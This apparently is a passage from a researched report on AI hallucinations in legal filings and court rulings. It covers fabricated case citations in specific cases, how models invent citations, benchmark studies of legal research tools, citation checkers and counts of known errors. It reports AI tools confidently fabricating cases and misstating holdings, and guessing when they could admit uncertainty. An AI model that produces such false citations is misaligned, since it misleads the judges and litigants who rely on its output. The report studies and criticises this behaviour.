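Bonar cited the cases again when Torres appealed. After Torres's side said the cases were invented, she insisted that *Twigg* was a legitimate decision and gave a date and two more citations for it, all false. She later admitted that *Twigg* did not exist and said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's official record.

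This excuse is weak because Bonar had cited both cases before any court did, and because it does not explain the extra details. In *Citation Laundering* (2026), James Mixon, a senior attorney at a different division of the same appeals court, named the way fake cases pass through real documents.

The appeals judges agreed that the commissioner had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but they left the order in place. They held that Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer drafted the order and never objected. They fined Bonar $5,000 and did not fine Torres's lawyer.

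A month earlier, Mixon (2026) had argued for the opposite rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*: courts should automatically reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, whether or not the fabrication changed the result. Under his rule, Torres would have won a new decision. But a lawyer who noticed a fake case could also say nothing, wait for the ruling and use the fake to overturn it if the client lost. The forfeiture rule discourages that, but here the client bore the consequences of a lawyer's failure to look up two cases.

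### When there is nobody to object

In all of these cases, the side hurt by the fake citations had a lawyer on appeal, including *Shahid*, where the Georgia Court of Appeals listed one for the wife. This is probably because cases brought by people without lawyers seldom reach an appeals court, not because those people are safer. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no access to a legal database and may not know that a case cited in a judge's order could be fake.

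Joe Patrice of the legal news site Above the Law, quoted in Willison (2025), had long expected trouble when a litigant can't spot a fake citation and a busy judge signs the other side's draft. If one side doesn't appear, as often happens in debt cases and divorces, the other side's lawyer may write both the motion and the order, and only the judge has a reason to read either closely. The Volokh Conspiracy noted in March 2026 that most state trial court decisions produce no detailed written order. Many written orders never reach Westlaw either, so an outsider would have trouble finding the mistakes.

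Having a lawyer on each side helps, but not reliably. Torres's lawyer copied the fake citations, and in another case a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, nearly made the same mistake in 2025 while serving as a special master, an outside official whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reported that he found the citations in one brief convincing and almost put them into an order. Then he noticed that he could not verify some of them. The law firms responsible had to pay $31,100.

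## How reliable are the AI tools that judges use?

Wilner avoided putting fake cases into an order because he tried to look them up. In a November 2026 test, the best current models invented almost no citations. Misstatements of real law are much more common, even in tools that draw on a legal database. The main newer tests of legal research leave out Westlaw's AI, which more judges in the survey had used than any other product.

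### How a model invents a case

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given everything written so far, then adds one of the more likely ones and repeats the process.

A chatbot can write a case citation without looking anything up. Suppose someone asks one for a decision that lets Ruth Calder sue late. In the briefs and opinions that the model was trained on, a case name usually follows a statement of law, so the model writes a case name next. It writes *Marlow v. Tidewater Freight* because a person's name, "v." and a company's name fit an employment dispute. It then adds a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page number and a year, because American citations look like that.

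The process that produces fake citations usually produces correct ones for famous cases. The training text contains *Brown v. Board of Education* next to its real citation so many times that the correct numbers are far likelier than any others. For an obscure case, many different numbers may be about equally likely, and the model produces one of them anyway. Models learn what a citation looks like much more easily than they learn which citations are real, so the fakes look convincing.

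A model asked for a case it doesn't have could say so instead of inventing one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes an explanation by Adam Kalai and colleagues for why models often don't. Training and testing mostly reward right answers and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a model that guesses on 100 questions and gets 20 right outscores one that leaves all 100 blank. For court use, admitting uncertainty should score better than guessing, because someone can search for a missing citation, but a false one can end up in a ruling.

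In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often AI models produce fake case citations. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the early models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

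These rates understate the models' citation errors, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fake only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its volume and page. They did not count real cases that the model misdescribed. However, they based the prompts on filings in which courts had already found AI errors, so ordinary requests might produce fewer errors. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes their citations more work to check.

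GPT-5.1 is now an old model. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the citations they produced from memory. The rate is probably higher for American case law, because Thai statutes are a fixed list of laws with numbered sections, while American courts have issued millions of decisions. Still, the result suggests that the 2025 rates no longer apply to the best models.

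Weaker models still invent citations. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper current model, invented 14.9% of those it gave, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. A court buying a "legal" model should therefore ask how it was tested.

### What a case database fixes

Most legal AI tools search for relevant sources before writing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software typically turns the user's question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches a database of cases and statutes for passages with similar numbers. It gives the closest passages to the language model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on them, and the tool links the answer to its sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to letting the model take an open-book exam.

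Linking answers to documents in a legal database greatly reduces the number of nonexistent cases, because each link has to lead to a real document. One judge who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had no staff and hoped for access to the AI features of the two big legal databases, trusting that the cases they returned would exist. That trust is mostly justified, but it covers only whether the cases exist.

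The search can still return the wrong case. It looks for similar text, but a case's legal authority also depends on factors such as which court decided it and whether a later court overruled it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it returned a real Virginia decision by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search selected this case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

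Even when a model has the right case, it can confuse who said what. An opinion usually describes the facts and both sides' arguments before giving the decision, and an appeals court's opinion may come with a dissent, in which an outvoted judge explains why they disagree with the majority. Calder's search might find a dissent that fits her question, arguing that courts should excuse late filing when a letter went to an old address. If the model presents that argument as the holding (what the court decided), its answer will link to a real case but state the opposite of the law.

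Westlaw's tool made a similar mistake in the Stanford tests. It reported that a court had recognized users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life, but the court had only been describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

The tool may also misstate a case's outcome. When the researchers queried Westlaw's tool, it stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*, when the Court had held the opposite. Lexis's tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. These errors are of the same kind as the three misstated outcomes in Neals's *CorMedix* opinion, and a judge who checks only that the link works will miss them.

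Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, which made the mistake harder to notice. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and that a safeguard then removed any citation Westlaw had flagged as bad law, leaving the mistake in place.

Outright invention did not disappear either. Westlaw's tool attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph that they do not contain.

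### The Stanford study

The examples above come from what Magesh and colleagues call the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools. This means the researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published their questions and plan before running the test, so they could not pick the questions that made the tools look worst.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned points on which courts disagree or the law had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption for the tool to correct. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches practical guides instead of cases. They also tested GPT-4 without a database.

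Legally trained graders marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals, and correct answers that cited no source, as incomplete. This definition of hallucination is much broader than inventing a case. It is also broader than the one LexisNexis relied on when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, because a tool could meet that definition even if every link led to a real but irrelevant case.

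| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which contain more statements that could be wrong. A fourth person re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but it means that differences of a few percentage points between tools should not count for much.

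Over a third of the questions dealt with disputed or changing law, where the researchers expected AI to struggle, so the study's overall error rate does not show how often AI gets an ordinary question wrong. But the error rate on general research questions was also high, so the hard questions alone do not explain the result.

The bigger limitation is that the tests date from March to May 2024. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), came out a year later, which makes the results look newer than they are, and papers published in 2026 still cite them as evidence about legal AI. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study also predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and a CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

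When Wu asked about the study, both companies replied that their tools had improved significantly and that users could check an answer by following the links. The claim of improvement is plausible, because the underlying models have improved a great deal, but it comes from the sellers and needs a new test with published results.

### What newer tests found

The closest successor is *VLAIR*, for which the testing company Vals AI collected answers in July 2025 to 200 questions about US law, based on samples from large law firms. It compared three legal AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with practicing lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing their source.

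The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools did better on sources, averaging 6 points more than ChatGPT. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

These results are relevant to McCormack's argument that AI drafts deserve the same treatment as law clerks' drafts, because they suggest that AI may already be at least as accurate as a human researcher on self-contained research questions. But Vals AI acknowledges that the lawyers may have lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers still did better than the AI tools on four of the ten types of question, and most of the tools did much worse when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

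Graders could give partial credit, so an 80% score does not mean that exactly one answer in five was wrong. The score is also not directly comparable with the 65% that Magesh and colleagues gave Lexis+ AI, because the questions, marking and products were all different.

Westlaw and Lexis did not take part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted in October 2025 that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is also its customer. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, so the scores may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole.

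*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined systems built for research, so the study needed no vendor's permission. The systems combined two search methods with four language models and answered questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 20% of the best system's answers, and nearly half of the worst system's, contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the evidence.

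With only the search method changed, the share of GPT-5's answers on data protection law that contained at least one such claim went from 20% to 36%. A court checking a tool's reliability therefore has reason to ask the vendor about the search method as well as the model.

The exact percentages warrant caution. For several systems, Das and colleagues report more answers with a contradicted claim than answers with a claim that was either contradicted or unsupported, which is impossible if they applied both definitions to the same set of labels. All four models are also old by now, so the results are better evidence of how search and writing interact than of how well the best tools a court could buy in December 2026 perform.

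Demir tested how current models respond when the right case is missing, as it will be if the search step fails. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and asked what the case cited in it had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 81%.

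These results are bad for anyone who expects a tool to report when it has found nothing. They are probably worse than a judge would see in practice, because Demir tested small, cheap models at low reasoning settings and gave them a list of tempting wrong answers, which encourages guessing. A stronger model at a higher reasoning setting may do better.

Some recent evidence about Thomson Reuters' products also comes from court cases rather than tests. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed the lawyer Steven Howe from a drug trafficking appeal. Howe had used CoCounsel to prepare two briefs, which included quotations that appear in no legal authority, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026). The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", according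 to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026). Demir mentions another federal case, from October 2026, in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate for products with so many users. But *Farris* is evidence that a fabricated quotation doesn't have to come from a general-purpose chatbot.

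*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, found few empirical tests of legal AI. Those tests measured different things, and each covered particular tools at one moment while the tools kept changing, which is a real problem for a judge choosing a product today. The best estimate from this evidence is that a good tool rarely invents a case but still gets something wrong in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of answers. That range is a judgment, and no test of Westlaw's or Lexis's current research tools supports it directly.

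### Using AI to check citations

Goddard's and Rodriguez's chambers use AI to check citations as well as to find them. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI checks citations by planting errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and adding some AI-written descriptions of cases. The best system, GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, found 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of misquotations and 83% of misrepresented cases, but only 53% of wrong page references.

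The tool also raised many false alarms. Liu and colleagues' combined score implies that only about four in ten of the citations the tool flagged were wrong. That may be tolerable for a clerk who reads every case anyway, but a clerk who is short of time may start to ignore the warnings.

Combining models can help. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But this made more work for people, because the share of questions sent for human review even though the right holding was there rose from 3% to nearly 13%.

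### What a 17% error rate would mean for a ruling

A judge or clerk may ask an AI tool many questions while working on one ruling, so the risk of error is higher for the ruling than for a single answer. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real court.

Suppose that each answer has a 17% chance of containing an error, as for Lexis+ AI in 2024, and that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 16%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

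1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

Now suppose that someone checks every answer and catches 95% of the errors. The chance that an answer contains an error nobody catches falls to 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.85%, and the chance of at least one in ten answers is

1 − 0.9915¹⁰ ≈ 8%.

The table gives the same result, the chance of at least one uncaught error in ten answers, for other assumptions.

| Errors per answer | No checking | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 95% |
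|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 98% | 49% | 15% |
| 17% | 84% | 29% | 8% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 2% |

Careful checking can matter more than the accuracy of the tool. If a tool is wrong 17% of the time and checks catch 95% of its errors, about 0.9% of its answers will be errors that get through. An unchecked tool that is wrong 5% of the time lets through more than five times as many.

The assumption that citation errors are independent is wrong, as shown by the law clerk's AI memo in which 10 of the 11 cases were fake. If each citation had an independent 25% chance of being fake, the rate for early ChatGPT models, fewer than one 11-case memo in 100,000 would contain that many fakes. More likely, the errors had a common cause, such as a weak tool or a question on which few real cases exist. Clustered errors affect fewer rulings than the calculation implies, but they affect some of those rulings very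 badly.

The memo shows that an AI tool available to someone in a federal chambers could fail almost completely on a real legal question. The clerk, who had just done the research properly, noticed the failure. But the memo is a poor guide to how reliable such tools are. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used. Nobody counted the AI memos that turned out fine, and a clerk has little reason to tell the judge about those.

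Judges' actual use of these tools could be safer than the illustration. Current tools are probably better than those of 2024. Many errors don't affect the ruling, because the judge discards the answer or the false detail has no bearing on the case. Routine questions about settled law are also easier than many of those in the Stanford study.

The risk could also be greater, because a complicated case may need far more than ten questions. Several judges in the survey said that their chambers use AI for a first look at unfamiliar areas of law. This is sensible, but it means they use the tool where they are least able to spot a mistake. The 95% figure for checking is also only an assumption. Errors that survive a check tend to be subtle, like a misread holding, and a case database does least to prevent those.

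### Summaries and chronologies

None of this directly shows whether a judge can trust an AI summary of a transcript or a timeline of a case. Magesh and colleagues left out such tasks because the judge supplies the documents and the tool does not have to find the law. The relevant test is whether the output matches the documents, not whether it is right about the law.

Some judges see using AI on a fixed set of documents as the safer use. One judge who was very optimistic about AI called it a huge time saver for summarizing trial transcripts and locating testimony in this kind of "closed universe".

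Giving an AI tool the documents should make it less likely to invent things, but one judge's survey answer about a made-up witness suggests that even supplying the whole transcript may not prevent it. The judge didn't name the tool or give a date, so the answer can't show how often this happens or whether a current model would do it. An invented witness is relatively easy to catch, since the transcript lists who testified.

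AI tools have done better in tests of summarizing than in tests of research. In February 2025, Vals AI published scores for seven legal tasks, including summaries, transcript analysis and chronologies. CoCounsel scored highest at summarizing documents, with 77.2% against 50.3% for the lawyers, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that another tool, Vincent AI, beat the lawyers at summaries and transcript analysis. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Lexis+ AI withdrew from these tasks.

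These scores weaken Greenfield's worry that AI summaries lose important details, or at least suggest that human summaries lose them too. They don't rule it out, because the best tool was still well short of a perfect score in early 2025, and a lawyer who writes a short summary may have left things out on purpose. Intellek also doesn't include chronologies among the four tasks on which it says AI tools can outperform lawyers.

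*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that AI summaries will contain some false statements, and focuses on helping a person find omissions and unsupported claims. This suits a judge's needs better than an average score does. A chronology of Calder's case with 19 of 20 dates right would score 95%, but she could still lose if the missing date was the day in June when she learned that Bexley had fired her.

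## How many AI errors reach rulings, and who catches them?

If an AI chronology left out the day Calder learned she had lost her job, the mistake would probably never appear in any count of AI errors, because the available counts cover only mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count, an online database of decisions from around the world that deal with AI hallucinations. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). NPR's April figure, in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, was more than 1,200.

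Nearly all of these cases concern false material that someone filed with a court, not a judge's own ruling. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) includes a breakdown for April 2026 from a tracker whose total is close to Charlotin's. Of 1,345 incidents, 803 involved people without lawyers, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges.

At least three more decisions naming a judge followed in May. Two were *Payne* and *H. C.*, which Charlotin lists under both the lawyer and the judge because the judge took the false law from the lawyer. The third came from India, where a party's lawyer complained that most of the Supreme Court judgments a company tribunal in Mumbai had cited could not be found. Charlotin marks the use of AI in that case as alleged. He also lists a Québec arbitrator whose award a court annulled in April for relying on nonexistent authorities.

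Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, later counted 1,492 US entries in a copy of the database downloaded on 12 October. People without lawyers accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and the other 20 or so named neither. The count does not separate out judges, who could be in either of the last two groups because Vaquill AI counted an entry for "Lawyer; Judge" as a lawyer's. The number of American rulings publicly known to contain AI errors is probably in the tens.

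### How a case gets into the database

Charlotin can count a fake citation only if someone notices it, a court writes about it in a publicly available decision, and he or one of his informants finds that decision. He uses tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

Charlotin's stated rule is that the court must have discussed AI in more than a passing reference, and must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some judges' decisions in which AI use is only alleged, and calls this a judgment call. Listing *H. C.* also took judgment, because the appeals court's opinion never mentions AI and Charlotin lists its use as "implied".

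The database has nothing to record if a judge spots a fake case and ignores it, or quietly replaces a bad order. Without the company's letter and a senator's questions, very little would have connected Neals's withdrawn *CorMedix* opinion with AI.

The count also depends on which courts are easy to search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases in Charlotin's data in June. But Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the vast majority of American cases are in state courts. Only the federal courts collect their filings in one place. Some of the difference may be real, because many state cases are small and involve little legal research. Still, it is hard to believe that state courts receive only half as many fake citations as federal courts, and many of theirs probably go unrecorded.

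Other counts have similar limits. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, including some where AI use was only suspected.

### Is the problem shrinking?

New cases seem to have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He also appears to be adding cases more slowly. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, or three to four a day. In December 2025 he was adding five or six a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

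Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, since the best current models rarely invent citations in tests. But judges may also have stopped writing about fake cases now that they are no longer a novelty, and the latest quarter's count will rise as he finds decisions he missed. The count also depends on one person keeping up with the work, which Charlotin told Bloomberg Government was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

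Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem and that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". In July 2025, when he had listed only 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more", as MPR News (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because many hidden cases could still be a small share of all filings. His reassurance is more credible because he offers a citation checker, PelAIkan, and would benefit if people thought the problem was serious. However, he was talking about filings more than rulings.

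### The missing denominator

The error rate is the number of faulty rulings divided by the total number of rulings that AI helped produce. Nobody knows the second number. Judges in the Northwestern survey were asked whether they used AI, not how many of their rulings involved it, and many judges can't say what their clerks or the lawyers used.

The number of undiscovered errors is equally uncertain. The table below shows how much the two unknowns matter. It assumes 20 known faulty rulings, roughly the tracker's April figure for judges plus the May entries. The other figures are invented for illustration. "AI-assisted" here includes rulings that took AI text from a lawyer's brief.

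| Share of faulty rulings that become known | Faulty rulings in total | Error rate if 20,000 rulings were AI-assisted | Error rate if 500,000 were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 250 |

The 20 known cases are consistent with an error rate of one in ten or one in 20,000. They don't show whether nearly all such cases have been found or only a small fraction.

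How the known cases came to light partly indicates which rows are realistic. In *Shahid*, *Campos and Munoz*, *Payne*, *H. C.* and *Henry County*, the public learned of the problem from an appeals court. Most trial court rulings are never appealed, and many people who lose cannot afford to appeal, so the top row is probably too optimistic for state trial courts. It may be about right for invented cases in large federal lawsuits, where well-paid lawyers on both sides read every page.

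Random checks of rulings would settle much of the question of how many AI errors reach them. Scientific publishing offers a model because its references, like case citations, can be checked for existence. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators of online paper archives and journals' own checks had caught only a fraction of them. The result shows that a list of known cases can include far fewer fakes than an audit would find. It doesn't establish that most fakes in rulings go unnoticed, because the losing side in court has a motive to look for them.

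Researchers could quite easily audit rulings for invented cases by drawing a random sample of orders, including state trial court orders, and looking up every citation. No court system appears to have published such an audit.

### Who does the checking?

The survey respondent who had carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time said that hallucinated cases in briefs would probably go unnoticed unless the other side pointed them out. A caseload that size leaves little time to check citations. A judge who spent 2,000 hours a year on cases would have about 34 minutes for each of 3,500 cases, or 22 minutes for each of 5,500. Many of those cases would need no ruling that year, but the briefs in those that did could contain dozens of citations.

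Judges find some fake citations themselves. Bloomberg Government described a Texas lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied. The judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, complained that the Laredo court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

Catching AI errors depends much on the opposing lawyers. Peter Henderson, the Princeton researcher who helped test AI citation checkers, told Ars Technica, in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, that only a few fakes are likely to be overlooked because opponents generally flag them. But opponents have reasons not to check citations. The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out in June 2026 that many citations support minor, uncontroversial points, and that the client pays for the time spent checking them. Even after software flags an error, a lawyer has to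 make sure it isn't a typo before complaining to the judge.

Judges are starting to expect lawyers to catch errors in the other side's filings. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which Judge Hector LaSalle asked the landowner's lawyer why that side had not raised the errors in the opposing brief. If other judges do the same, lawyers will find more fakes, and Charlotin's count could rise even if the number of fakes falls.

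Opponents are best placed to catch fake cases cited by people who have no lawyer, because the other side is then often a company or government agency with lawyers and a legal database. A person without a lawyer may have no such database to check the cases an opposing lawyer cites. This could partly explain why people without lawyers dominate the US entries. They may cite more fake cases, but they are also more likely to face someone who can catch them. The incidents most likely to be missing are those in which the opposing party had no lawyer, which are also the ones where a judge is most likely to adopt the false law.

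Once the error is in a ruling, the losing side usually has to find it. Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) argued that other lawyers may be less suspicious of a judge's opinion than of a brief. Before the errors in Neals's *CorMedix* opinion were widely known, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited it in their case. Outlook's lawyers caught the problem and told the judge that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies".

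### Do people check AI text properly?

Posner's argument and the replies to it depend on how well judges and clerks check AI output. The reasons to expect automation bias are better developed than the evidence that it occurs in chambers.

Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), which draws on interviews with nine judges and judicial officers and eight other experts, gives two reasons why checking may fail. AI text sounds coherent and confident, so readers may be less skeptical of it. AI also makes mistakes that no human would. For example, if a legal claim requires proof of three things, AI may add a fourth. A judge who reviews the text like a junior lawyer's draft won't be looking for that kind of mistake.

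The company sells AI to courts, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem. It offers no experiment to support its claim, but something very similar happened in *H. C.*, where the judge adopted an extra legal requirement from the father's brief. It is unknown whether AI wrote that brief, so the case shows only that a judge can miss this type of mistake.

In 2025, Wilner nearly relied on fake citations but caught them when he checked. The episode is evidence that fluent AI text can persuade an experienced judge and that checking works, but it can't show how often other judges would have caught the errors.

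It would be useful to give law clerks draft opinions with planted errors, tell half of them that AI wrote the drafts, and count how many errors each group finds. The experiment would also need realistic deadlines, because a clerk who knows researchers are watching and has only one draft to read will probably check more carefully than one with ten motions due on Friday.

### Why misread cases escape

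A quick search can show that a case like *Marlow v. Tidewater Freight* is invented. A misreading of a real case is harder to confirm, because a clerk has to decide whether the draft's description is wrong or just generous, and two good lawyers may disagree. A court that finds such a mistake may also blame it on ordinary bad lawyering and never mention AI.

Of the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's database on 30 May 2026, 42 included something wholly invented, such as a case, a legal rule or an exhibit. Only one listed misrepresented law and nothing else. In tests of current legal AI tools, misstatements are much more common than invented cases, so the database mostly records the kind of error these tools make less often. If judges and lawyers move to better tools, the database's count could fall while many misstatements remain.

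Some AI errors involve no false statement. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which the strongest models wrote briefs and sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A reader can notice a missing argument only by knowing that it was there. The tests give some support to Greenfield's worry that AI summaries omit arguments without anyone noticing, though writing a brief is a different task from summarizing one.

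### What checking software catches

Software can do the easiest part of the work. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, runs a free tool that looks up a citation in its case database, CourtListener, and shows the case it leads to. A version for developers checks every citation in a document against the more than 18 million in the database and flags any it can't find.

A flag means only that the citation is missing from that database. Some real opinions are available only in paid databases, and some are not even in those. A match shows that the case exists, but not that it supports the point it is cited for. Another kind of software, a citator, shows whether later courts have overturned a case. The established citators require paid subscriptions, and Free Law Project is still building a free one.

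AI checkers go further by reading the opinions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report that GPT-5 with search tools caught all of the nonexistent cases they had planted and 97% of citations that paired a real location with the wrong case name. It found only 18% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. (Their full paper gives a higher figure for page references, 53%.)

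These results suggest that no chambers has a good excuse for issuing a ruling that cites a nonexistent case. But the checker still missed about one in six misrepresented cases, and a quick human check is also likely to miss those errors. Charlotin told AFP that he cannot guarantee his own checker makes no mistakes either.

Citation checkers don't normally compare a ruling with the case file. Like Wingate's printouts, they would have caught *Cousins* but not the false parties and witnesses. AI could probably help with that comparison too, but if a judge's chambers used one AI tool to write the order and another to check it, a person would still need to settle disagreements between the two.

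Software might be most useful in cases where nobody opposes a filing, because it could do some of the checking that an opponent would normally do. Liu and colleagues mention that Stanford and Los Angeles County have introduced AI tools to look for defects in default judgments, which courts issue when one side doesn't respond. They suggest screening filings for false citations in the same way.

Legal databases also try to stop fake citations from spreading. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw adds a notice to decisions that discuss AI-invented citations, usually within a day or two, warning that those citations are not the court's own. This helps researchers who find a fake case mentioned in an order punishing a lawyer, but not those reading a ruling that relies on a fake nobody has noticed.

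### Are rulings written without AI any better?

McCormack and other defenders of AI are right that the fair comparison is with human work. A tool that puts an error into one ruling in 50 would be an improvement if clerks working without it put a similar error into one in 20.

The human error rate is also unknown. Appeals courts reverse many rulings, but usually over disagreements about the law rather than misquoted cases, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of careless errors. A careless error that didn't affect the outcome may never appear in an appeals opinion.

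The best direct evidence is an unplanned finding by Liu and colleagues. Their appeal briefs dated from 2012 to 2021, before AI writing was common. Besides the planted errors, the AI checker found more than ten citation slips that the original lawyers had missed. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, and another quoted a court as writing "jurisdiction over" where the opinion had "jurisdiction of".

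The full set had 1,300 entries, most of them from these briefs, so the known errors were rare. But the researchers were not looking for errors, so the true number may be higher. Lawyers, not judges, wrote these briefs, and a ruling should go through more checking than a brief.

The slips are also much less serious than most AI errors in rulings. A reader who looks in volume 216 and finds the wrong case can find the right one by searching for its name, and the changed preposition hardly affects the meaning. An invented case can supply a rule that no court ever adopted. Liu and colleagues write that citations to invented cases were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. Comparing only the number of errors would therefore make AI look better than it should.

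It is much less clear whether AI misreads cases more often than people do, because people also misdescribe precedents and skip arguments. Erica Yew, a California judge, told Thomson Reuters that courts have dealt with the same issues for a long time, but that they are now "more pervasive and sometimes harder to detect". McCormack also makes the first point. Testing whether the errors are more common now would require checking old rulings as closely as people now check those they suspect AI wrote.

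## What rules bind judges who use AI, and who holds them to account?

No national rule governs when federal judges may use AI, how they must check its output or whether they must tell the parties. As of December 2026, the main national policy is a set of interim suggestions from July 2025, which judges are free to ignore and the courts have never published. Judges' ordinary duties still apply, including competence, but a federal judge who issues one error-ridden ruling is unlikely to face any formal penalty.

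### The interim guidance

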